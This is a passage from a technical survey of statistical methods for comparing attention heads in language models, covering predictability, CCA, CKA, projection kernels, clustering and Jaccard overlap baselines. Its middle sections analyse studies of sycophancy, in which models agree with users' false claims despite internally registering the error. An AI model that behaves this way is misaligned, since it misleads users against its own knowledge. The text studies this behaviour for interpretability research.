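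$$\mathrm{OD}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\operatorname{rank}(W_{K,h})-\operatorname{rank}\big([W_{K,1},\dots,W_{K,H}]\big).$$

If no head's directions can be built from those of the others, the two terms are equal and the result is 0. After 100 training steps, the result was below 5 for keys, queries and values, so the large overlap between keys described above developed later in training.

Aligned weights probably explain only part of the high $R^2$. If most of the variation in a trained model's residual stream lies in a few directions, almost any two heads will reflect that variation and predict each other, even if their weights are unrelated. Applying random key matrices to the trained model's residual stream would show how much of the predictability comes from the inputs alone.

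### Rebuilding half of the key-value cache

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache can take up much of the available memory. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* tried to halve it by storing the keys and values of only half the heads and rebuilding the rest from these by regression. This tests whether regression estimates with a high $R^2$ can replace a head's actual keys and values.

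An algorithm chose which heads to rebuild. Each chosen head had to have a minimum number of good predictors among the stored heads. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Full cache | Half rebuilt | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 |

These losses are substantial, and the averages understate them because a model can get many of the questions right by guessing. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Llama fell from 73.9% to 61.4%, losing about half of its advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

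The regressions also depend on the text used to fit them. In a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, accuracy on a coding test fell from 58.4% to 39.6% with regressions fitted to code, to 20.1% with those fitted to maths problems, and to 12.8% with those fitted to psychology questions. In other cases the regressions transferred much better between subjects, and those fitted to psychology questions slightly improved accuracy on law questions.

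Keys were easier to replace than values. The same model averaged 36.8% on a group of maths tests. Rebuilding half of the keys lowered that average by 2.0 points, rebuilding half of the values lowered it by 4.3, and doing both lowered it by 6.7. This fits the finding that training aligns the key weights of different heads but not their value weights.

The variance that the regressions fail to explain may include directions that vary little but matter for the task. Errors in one layer also change the inputs to every later layer. (A later section covers ablation tests, which ask more directly whether one head can do another's work.)

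### CCA, SVCCA and CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two sets of vectors symmetrically. It looks for a weighted sum of the first head's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\operatorname{corr}(Xa,\,Yb).$$

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. A common summary is the average of the correlations across all pairs. These correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^{\top}Q_Y$, where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $X$ and $Y$.

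This second form shows why CCA fails with too few samples. Centred data from $n$ prompts span at most $n-1$ dimensions. If two heads with 64 coordinates each are recorded on 65 prompts, both will generally fill the same 64-dimensional space. Every singular value of $Q_X^{\top}Q_Y$ is then 1, so CCA gives a perfect correlation even if the recorded values are random.

Adding prompts reduces the problem only gradually. With 100 prompts, two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 99-dimensional space must share at least 64 + 64 − 99 = 29 dimensions, so at least 29 of the correlations are exactly 1. The table below gives approximate scores for two unrelated heads whose 64 coordinates are independent noise.

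| Prompts | Largest CCA correlation | $R^2$ without held-out data | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

SVCCA reduces the problem by first applying SVD to each head's vectors and keeping only the top components that together explain, say, 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those components, which requires fewer prompts because there are fewer coordinates. But the result depends on the cut-off, and the discarded components may affect the model's output despite their small variance.

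CCA also ignores the size of the directions it matches, because it allows any reweighting of the coordinates. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes size into account:

$$\operatorname{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Rotating a head's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change linear CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Suppose two heads carry the same two uncorrelated signals, with variances of 100 and 1 in the first head and 1 and 100 in the second. Both CCA correlations are 1, and so is $R^2$, because each head can be reconstructed exactly from the other. Linear CKA is only about 0.02, because the signal with most of the variance in one head has very little of it in the other.

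$R^2$ and CCA are more useful for checking whether two heads contain the same information, and CKA is more useful for checking whether they mostly vary in the same way. Because CKA emphasizes high-variance directions, it is also sensitive to outliers, and a few tokens with massive activations can determine most of the score.

When each head has only one number per prompt, all these measures depend only on the Pearson correlation $r$. CCA equals $|r|$, and both $R^2$ and linear CKA equal $r^2$.

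Bali and colleagues used a non-linear version of CKA to compare the residual streams of their retrained models, and concluded that the residual stream is more stable than the attention heads. The conclusion is plausible, since the retrained models predict text about equally well. But they compared CKA scores for residual stream vectors with cosine similarities for attention maps, and a CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a closer match than a cosine similarity of 0.8.

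### Differential attention makes heads less alike

Changing the architecture can also change how similar heads are. In a Differential Transformer, each head computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

$$A_{\text{diff}}=A_1-\lambda A_2,$$

where the model learns $\lambda$ during training. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained such a model and compared it with a standard transformer. Its heads had less similar attention maps, as measured by cosine distance, and lower CKA between their outputs. Using fewer, wider heads in a standard transformer did not have the same effect, so the smaller number of heads in the differential model doesn't explain the difference.

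Some of this reduction may come directly from the subtraction. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ both place a lot of attention on the first token, the subtraction removes much of it, and with it a large part of what different heads have in common. This is similar to dropping an attention sink before comparing maps. The reduction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the heads do more varied things, although Kong and colleagues also found that importance was spread more evenly across heads.

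The two maps within each head were very similar overall, but noticeably less so for the 5% of tokens that received the most attention. A similarity score for whole attention maps can therefore be high mainly because the maps match on tokens that hardly matter.

### Comparing the weights of two heads

Heads can be compared using their weights, without depending on prompts. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021 to measure how strongly a later head can read what an earlier head writes. It is the coupling coefficient from the section on weights, $\lVert W'W\rVert_F/(\lVert W'\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F)$, where $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $W'$ is the later head's QK or OV matrix (transposed where necessary).

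The score gives the most weight to directions with large singular values. Suppose each matrix has one direction with singular value 10 and 63 directions with singular value 1. If the two strong directions match and the weak directions of one matrix are perpendicular to those of the other, the score is 100/163, or 0.61. If only the weak directions match, the score is 0.05.

Principal angles compare directions regardless of strength. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U^{\top}U'$. CCA does the same calculation on recorded activations instead of weights.

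Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}\cos^2\theta_i=\lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert_F^2.$$

The projection kernel counts shared dimensions. If two heads share 10 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. In the example with one strong direction, it is 1 for the first case and 63 for the second, the opposite of the composition score's ranking. Random subspaces also overlap a little. For GPT-2 small, the kernel between two random subspaces has an expected value of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, and a standard deviation of about 0.11. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this baseline as a strict significance test, since the kernel's values for real weights vary more than the formula predicts, even for types of connection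 that look nearly random.

They tested both measures on GPT-2 small, using role labels for 36 of its 144 heads. They took labels from earlier research on the IOI task and added their own for other heads that attend to the previous token or help continue repeated sequences. They used each measure to rank 9,504 pairs of heads, each pairing a head from an earlier layer with one from a later layer, and checked how well the top of the list picked out the labelled heads. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one.

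| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA of the weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity (match after the best rotation) | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The projection kernel did best for queries and keys, but linear CKA and Procrustes similarity were clearly better for values. The composition score was barely better than chance on average. In BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the projection kernel again had the highest average.

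Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the composition score had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop occurs because the selection excludes pairs that score moderately on both measures. But researchers usually look only at the top pairs, and the two measures produce quite different lists of those.

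Head 4.7 also stood out under the projection kernel because its weights overlap strongly with those of many earlier and later heads. It attends mostly from each token to itself, so it may pass information from earlier heads to later ones. The residual stream already does this, so it is unclear what the head adds.

Weight comparisons between heads leave out MLP layers, and they can miss connections that the model uses. Some known connections in the IOI circuit have low projection kernels, including those from heads that detect repeated names to the keys of the heads that suppress them. Labels based on the IOI task are also a narrow standard, because a measure may find real connections that matter only for other tasks. (A later section uses the overlap between the subspaces of two behaviours to predict side effects of steering.)

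### Turning correlations into clusters

With hundreds of heads, a list of pairwise scores is too long to read, so researchers often group similar heads. Pinier and colleagues grouped heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models completed patterns of symbols such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. In each model, the researchers selected the 20 heads whose outputs best matched brain recordings from people solving the same puzzles.

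They described each head by how it divided its attention among the seven visible symbols in each of eight patterns, giving 56 numbers. They subtracted each position's average across the patterns, so that a general preference for, say, the last symbol would not make two heads look alike. The distance between two heads was $d=1-r$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between their 56 numbers.

They then used average-linkage clustering, which starts with each head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. They stopped merging at a distance of 0.50. In the four-head table, this would merge A and B at a distance of 0 and leave C and D on their own, since every other distance is 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would give the same three groups.

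Real data are rarely this clear. Suppose heads X and Y correlate at 0.8, Y and Z at 0.7, and X and Z at 0.4. X and Y merge first, at a distance of 0.2. The average distance from Z to this pair is (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45, so Z joins them if the threshold is 0.50 but not if it is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.50, the group includes both X and Z, which correlate at only 0.4. Complete linkage, which requires every pair in a group to be within the threshold, would keep Z out.

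It therefore makes sense to report how the groups change across thresholds and new samples of prompts. The groups also depend on how the distance treats negative correlations. The distance $1-r$ puts heads with opposite profiles as far apart as possible, while $1-|r|$ puts them together.

In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found three clusters. Nine heads attended mainly to a symbol that appears only once, seven attended to repeated symbols, and the other four resembled both groups. Clustering each model separately gave between 3 and 13 groups. Among each model's three largest groups, one resembled the nine-head cluster in all 17 models, and one resembled the seven-head cluster in 13. These groups cover only 20 heads per model, out of 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B, so they are weak evidence of how heads in general divide up.

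The exact membership of the clusters also depended on the method. Pinier and colleagues tried another method, which used the average profiles of the two larger Llama clusters as templates and selected, from each model's 20 heads, those that correlated with a template at 0.50 or more. For each template, the selected heads exactly matched one of the model's own clusters in only 4 of the 17 models.

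Heads with similar profiles were not equally important. Removing the heads that most resembled the first profile generally did less damage than removing random heads, while removing those that most resembled the second did more. Heads selected for their large effect on the answer also attended, in the same patterns, to the symbol that appears only once, so their attention maps alone would not have distinguished them from heads that the model hardly uses.

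## Comparing sets of important heads with Jaccard overlap

Researchers can check whether two tasks rely on the same heads by listing the most important heads for each task and counting how many appear on both lists. The meaning of this count depends on how they score the heads, how long the lists are, and how much two lists for the same task would differ.

### From scores to an overlap

The researcher first gives every head a score for each task. The score might be the effect of zeroing or patching the head, or a measure that takes less compute, such as how much the head's output changes between two kinds of prompt. Some scores can be negative, so the researcher must decide whether a head that strongly harms the answer counts as important.

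The next step is to cut each ranking, either at the top $K$ heads or at a threshold score. A threshold can produce lists of very different lengths, which limits the Jaccard index. If one task has 10 heads above the threshold and another has 40, the index can't exceed 10/40, or 0.25, even if all 10 are on the longer list. In that case it helps to report the fraction of the shorter list that appears in the longer one.

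For two lists of $K$ heads with $m$ heads in common, many papers report the shared fraction $f=m/K$ instead of the Jaccard index. The two are related by

$$J=\frac{m}{2K-m}=\frac{f}{2-f}.$$

A shared fraction of 1/2 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 1/3, and a shared fraction of 2/3 corresponds to an index of 1/2. Readers can therefore easily misjudge the difference between two studies if one reports $f$ and the other reports $J$.

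### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose we draw two random lists of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads. Each head on the first list has a probability of $K/N$ of being on the second, so the lists share $K^2/N$ heads on average. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so two random lists of 15 share 1.08 heads on average. Two random lists of 104 share 52 on average, and an overlap of 52 gives a Jaccard index of 1/3 even though the lists are unrelated.

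The probability of sharing exactly $m$ heads follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(m)=\frac{\binom{K}{m}\binom{N-K}{K-m}}{\binom{N}{K}}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to make a second list with $m$ heads from the first list and the rest from outside it. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed overlap and all larger ones. With 208 heads and lists of 15, random lists share no heads about 31% of the time and four or more about 1.5% of the time. Four shared heads are therefore statistically significant, even though the Jaccard index is only 4/26, or 0.15.

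The invented four-head table can illustrate the same calculation with prompts in place of heads. For each head, we take the two prompts with the highest entries:

| Head | Top two prompts | Jaccard index with head A |
|---|---|---|
| A | p1, p2 | 1 |
| B | p1, p2 | 1 |
| C | p1, p4 | 1/3 |
| D | p1, p3 | 1/3 |

Two random pairs from four prompts are identical with probability 1/6, share one prompt with probability 4/6 and share none with probability 1/6. The average Jaccard index is therefore 1/6 × 1 + 4/6 × 1/3 = 7/18, or about 0.39. The index of 1/3 between A and C is slightly below this average, so it is not evidence of sharing. Even the perfect match between A and B would occur by chance with probability 1/6.

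If we rank the entries by absolute value instead, head A's top prompts become p1 and p4, head D's become p2 and p3, and their overlap falls from 1/3 to 0.

The formula $K^2/N$ assumes that important heads are equally likely to be in any layer. In practice, many tasks rely mostly on the same few layers, and this alone makes their lists overlap. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of 8 heads. If both lists of 15 came from the same four layers, there would be only 32 heads to choose from, and random lists would share 15²/32, or about 7. In general, if the two lists have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, which contains $n_\ell$ heads, the expected overlap is

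$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell}.$$

A layer-stratified permutation test checks whether two sets of important heads overlap more than their distribution across layers would predict. The researcher shuffles the "important" labels among the heads within each layer, recounts the overlap, and repeats this thousands of times. Each layer keeps the same number of important heads, so a real overlap larger than nearly all the shuffled ones is unlikely to come from the choice of layers alone.

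### How much two lists for the same task overlap

The overlap expected by chance is a baseline for unrelated lists, but researchers also need a baseline for two lists from the same task. They can split the task's prompts in half, make a list from each half, and measure the split-half overlap. If these two lists share only 10 of their 15 heads, two tasks whose lists share 9 may be using the same heads.

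Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that an overlap can be misleading without this comparison. They gave five Pythia models an induction task, continuing a repeated sequence of random words, in versions that differed in how common the words were in the model's training text. They found a circuit for each version using ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between heads and MLP blocks one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. They ran it three times per version, each time with newly sampled words. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of connections.

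| Model | Runs with the same word frequency | Runs with different word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Word frequency affects which connections ACDC selects, but only slightly. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.366 between runs on common words and runs on rare words, and 0.385 between runs with the same word frequency. The gap is larger than sampling error in every model, but it is too small to suggest that the largest model handles common and rare words quite differently.

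The scoring method can affect overlap more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two fast approximations to activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a mean of 0.56. Someone who scored one task with EAP-IG and another with RelP could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the tasks.

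### Sycophancy and judging false statements

Language models sometimes sycophantically agree with a user's false claim. They might fail to detect the error, or they might detect it and agree anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used overlapping heads to argue for the second explanation in twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

One set of prompts stated an answer to a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?", with the answer wrong in half the prompts and right in the other half. A second set, about different facts, asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey calls the second task factual lying, although the model is only judging a claim. For each task, he scored every head by how much its average write at the last token differs between wrong and right claims:

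$$w_h=\lVert W_O(\bar r_h^{\,\text{wrong}}-\bar r_h^{\,\text{right}})\rVert,$$

where $\bar r_h$ is the head's average output before the output projection.

He set $K$ to the square root of the number of heads, rounded up, so that random lists would share about one head in every model. The table shows the results for six of the models, with the Jaccard index calculated from the counts.

| Model | Heads | $K$ | Shared | Shared fraction | Jaccard | Times chance |
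|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 24 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 56 |

Across all twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, the probability that two random lists would share 13 or more heads is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Pandey also reports a layer-stratified test for eight of the models, and the overlap passed in all eight with p-values below 10⁻⁴, the smallest bound that 10,000 shuffles can give.

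The ratio to chance in the last column is a poor way to compare models of different sizes. Llama-3.1-70B's overlap is 56 times chance and Gemma-2-2B's is 12 times, although Gemma's lists match better. With this choice of $K$, the ratio can't exceed roughly the square root of the number of heads, which is about 14 for Gemma and 71 for Llama.

Pandey also repeated the analysis on two models with questions from another dataset, which gives something close to a within-task baseline. In Llama-3.3-70B, the lists from the two datasets shared 61 of 72 heads for sycophancy and 57 for judging statements. The lists for the two tasks shared 51 on the original dataset. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were 15, 14 and 13 out of 15. The two tasks' lists overlap almost as much as two lists for the same task.

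Part of this agreement comes from how Pandey defined the tasks. Both scores compare wrong claims with right ones, so a head that responds to false claims in general would rank highly on both. The overlap supports the idea that the model registers the user's error. But it can't explain why the model agrees with the error, because neither score contrasts cases where the model agrees with the user and cases where it disagrees.

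### Controls with other tasks

To test whether the shared heads respond specifically to correctness, Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with other tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Another task that involved judging correctness still shared 13 of 15 heads with sycophancy. When the task didn't require judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. Tasks about sentiment and topic gave overlaps of four to seven times the chance level.

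Unrelated tasks therefore share more heads than $K^2/N$ predicts. This makes the 13 shared heads less surprising than they appear under the hypergeometric test, though 13 is still well above the 5 in the control.

The same comparison weakens a second finding. Pandey also ranked heads on prompts that tell the model to lie, and compared the top heads with those for sycophancy. In seven models, the shared fraction ranged from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, the two sets shared 6 of 15 heads, hardly more than the 5 in the control, even though the Spearman correlation over all heads was 0.74. Much of this correlation could come from the many heads outside the top 15.

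Heads that write very large vectors can produce another kind of misleading overlap, because they can rank highly on almost any task if the score depends on vector size. In Gemma-3-27B, heads in the first layer write vectors about 100 times larger than those from heads in other layers. The two tasks' lists shared 8 of 15 heads, 70 times what chance would predict, but the vectors the top heads wrote for the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. Pandey excluded this model from the analysis of individual heads.

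### Patching and zeroing the shared heads

A head's write can change a lot between wrong and right claims without affecting the answer, so Pandey also ranked heads by patching them one at a time in three smaller models. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but it gives a Jaccard index of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the top 32 heads in the original ranking. The evidence that the same heads affect both tasks in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore much weaker than the first table suggests.

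Two tasks could also use the same heads but connect them differently. Path patching tests this by changing only what one head passes to a particular later head or to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on the two tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.993. In Phi-4, the correlations between sycophancy, judging statements and instructed lying ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. But a few connections with large effects may account for much of the correlation, as with the patching estimates in the previous section.

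Pandey then zeroed all 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model agreed with users' false claims 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing heads with similar output weights shifted the preference for agreeing by less than a sixth as much, so the effect probably depends on which heads are zeroed, not only on their number or strength.

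This suggests that the shared heads normally help Gemma-2-2B resist users' false claims. But Pandey selected these heads partly because their writes change most between true and false statements, and the model judges statements just as well without them. Other components may provide the same information, or the model may not use these heads' signal for that task. Either way, being on both lists does not mean a head is necessary for both tasks.

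The result did not carry over to every model. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with all the false claims before the intervention, zeroing the shared heads *lowered* agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy at judging statements stayed at 50%, which is chance level, so the test could hardly have detected any harm. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on agreement, which may be a sign of redundancy (see the next section).

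The overlap is also a poor measure of how often a model is sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but different later training. It agreed with false claims 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, yet the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

Pandey similarly found that training two models to disagree with users' false claims changed their answers much more than it changed their internal signal for wrong claims. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. To measure the internal signal, he trained probes to recognise wrong claims in the sycophancy prompts and tested them on true and false statements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes' scores fell only from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

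### Shared heads with different content

Two tasks can share heads even if those heads write different information for each task. Pandey tested this with contested opinions, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", which have no factually correct answer. In five models, some heads ranked in the top $K$ for sycophancy, for judging statements and for agreeing with opinions. The overlap was between 51 and 1,755 times as large as expected by chance.

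These ratios look enormous because random lists for three tasks share only $K^3/N^2$ heads on average. For Gemma-2-2B this is 15³/208², or about 0.08, so its ratio of 51 corresponds to four shared heads.

To compare how the models represent the tasks, Pandey computed a direction for each task from the difference between average residual streams. The directions for sycophancy and for judging statements had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.73 in six models. The opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. So the same heads can respond to both facts and opinions but write different content for each.

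The evidence for shared content is weaker in some models. Directions computed from prompts with shuffled labels can also have fairly high cosine similarities, because residual-stream vectors vary much more along some directions than others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.44 with the real labels, and 5% of shuffled versions exceeded 0.38. In five of six models, at least one of the top 20 heads also wrote in somewhat opposite directions for sycophancy and for judging statements.

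Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks shifted opinions slightly, towards agreeing in Gemma-2-2B and away from it in Llama-3.3-70B. A head's high rank for a task therefore doesn't show whether it pushes the model towards or away from an answer.

### How the cut-off changes the result

The Jaccard index and the ratio to chance can change in opposite directions as $K$ grows. Pandey also compared sparse autoencoder features at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, ranking all 65,536 for sycophancy and for judging statements. The Jaccard indices below follow from his counts.

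| $K$ | Shared features | Shared fraction | Jaccard | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1,311 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 315 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 269 |
| 200 | 94 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 154 |
| 500 | 229 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 60 |

From $K=10$ to $K=500$, the Jaccard index nearly triples while the ratio to chance falls by a factor of more than 20, so reporting only one value of $K$ could make the overlap look modest or extraordinary. It is better to report several values and include an unrelated task for comparison. At $K=100$, sycophancy and judging statements shared 41 features, but sycophancy also shared 24 with a film-review sentiment task, and judging statements shared 32 with that task.

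For heads, Pandey varied $K$ from 5 to 50 in ten models, and the overlap was always statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular choice of $K$, but a significant overlap can still be small.

Some methods have a second cut-off. Li and Subramani first selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks for each example, then kept those that appeared in a minimum share of the examples. Under RelP, requiring a component to appear in half the examples gave a mean Jaccard index between tasks of about 0.38. Requiring it to appear in every example reduced the index to nearly zero. The EAP-IG overlaps changed much less in most models.

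### Components that every task uses

Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. Their six tasks included addition, logic puzzles, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they zeroed its own circuit and measured the drop in accuracy, then subtracted the average drop caused by zeroing the other tasks' circuits. They call the difference the specificity gap.

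| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their tasks. Zeroing one task's circuit generally damaged another task about as much as zeroing that other task's own circuit. The circuits were still important for most tasks, since removing them did more harm than removing random components. Testing each circuit only on its own task would not have revealed the lack of specificity.

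MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components contains 24. If two such lists consisted entirely of MLP blocks, they would share at least 22, giving a Jaccard index of at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. The chance baseline should therefore treat heads and MLP blocks separately, as the layer-stratified test does with layers.

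The findings apply less directly to lists made only of heads, because 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks and only 3 were heads. One of these heads placed 76% of its attention on the first token, so it is probably an attention sink. Another placed 74% on the body of the prompt, especially on digits in addition problems and names in IOI. These heads seem to do general work that many tasks need.

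Removing the shared components from the lists didn't isolate what was specific to each task, either. In most cases, zeroing the components that appeared in only one task's circuit harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception. When its unique components were zeroed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

Neuron circuits were more specific to each task but less consistent across examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG. Smaller units may therefore distinguish tasks better without giving a stable description of any one task. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, so this trade-off may differ in larger ones.

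### Different connections, the same computation

Low overlap can also be misleading. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B contained about 2.8% of the model's connections. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.014, so an index of 0.37 is far above chance, even though most of the connections found in either circuit are not in both.

The unshared connections don't seem to be specialised for common or rare words, because they also help with words of frequencies other than the one for which ACDC selected them. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared for every word frequency and added those that appeared for only one. The average improvement on the other frequencies was 81% to 97% of the improvement on the original one. Adding the same number of random connections helped very little.

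These supposedly specific connections were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three runs for their word frequency. The connections that appeared for most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The likely explanation is that several connections can do the same job, and small differences between prompts determine which ones ACDC keeps.

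One result looked like specialisation, but Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the smaller ones. In a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for more common words transferred better than those for rarer words.

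A test that finds no specialisation is more convincing if it can detect specialisation when it exists. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, which were to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different components. The same test then found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both their connections and what they did.

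## Testing whether similar heads can replace one another

Two heads can score high on all the similarity measures above and still not be redundant, because the model may depend on both. To test this, researchers ablate each head alone, then both together, and compare the increase in loss from the joint ablation with the sum of the increases from the single ablations.

### Joint and single losses

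Let $L(S)$ be the drop in performance after ablating the set of heads $S$. For heads A and B, the interaction is

$$I(A,B)=L(\{A,B\})-L(\{A\})-L(\{B\}).$$

A positive interaction means that removing one head makes the other more important, as we would expect if they back each other up. If the interaction is zero, the effects of removing each head add up. If it is negative, the effects overlap, perhaps because the heads perform two steps of one computation and removing either step breaks it.

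In the invented four-head table, heads A and B have the entries 3 and 6 on prompt p1. Suppose these numbers measure how much each head supports the right answer, and the model answers correctly when A + B is at least 3. Removing A leaves 6 and removing B leaves 3, so the model still answers correctly in both cases and neither head seems to matter. Removing both leaves 0, so the model fails.

Now suppose the model needs a total of 9. Removing either head makes it fail, so both are necessary, even though the table's entries haven't changed and the two heads still have a correlation of 1.

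| Measure of performance | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, needs at least 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Right answer, needs at least 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total support | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

The last row shows that neither head changes its output to make up for the other. The first version has more support than it needs, so it makes sense to report a continuous score, such as the difference between two logits, alongside accuracy.

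*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text, when a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those examples, removing any single head did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, that share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even when removing one head didn't change the answer, it typically reduced the answer's lead, so counting only changed answers misses many partial contributions.

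By contrast, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that ablating six heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating each one alone. It concludes that the heads compensate for each other, but compensation should make the joint effect larger than the sum, since no head is left to compensate once all six are gone. More likely, the single ablations disrupt the same later step, or each one already disturbs the output about as much as the full ablation does.

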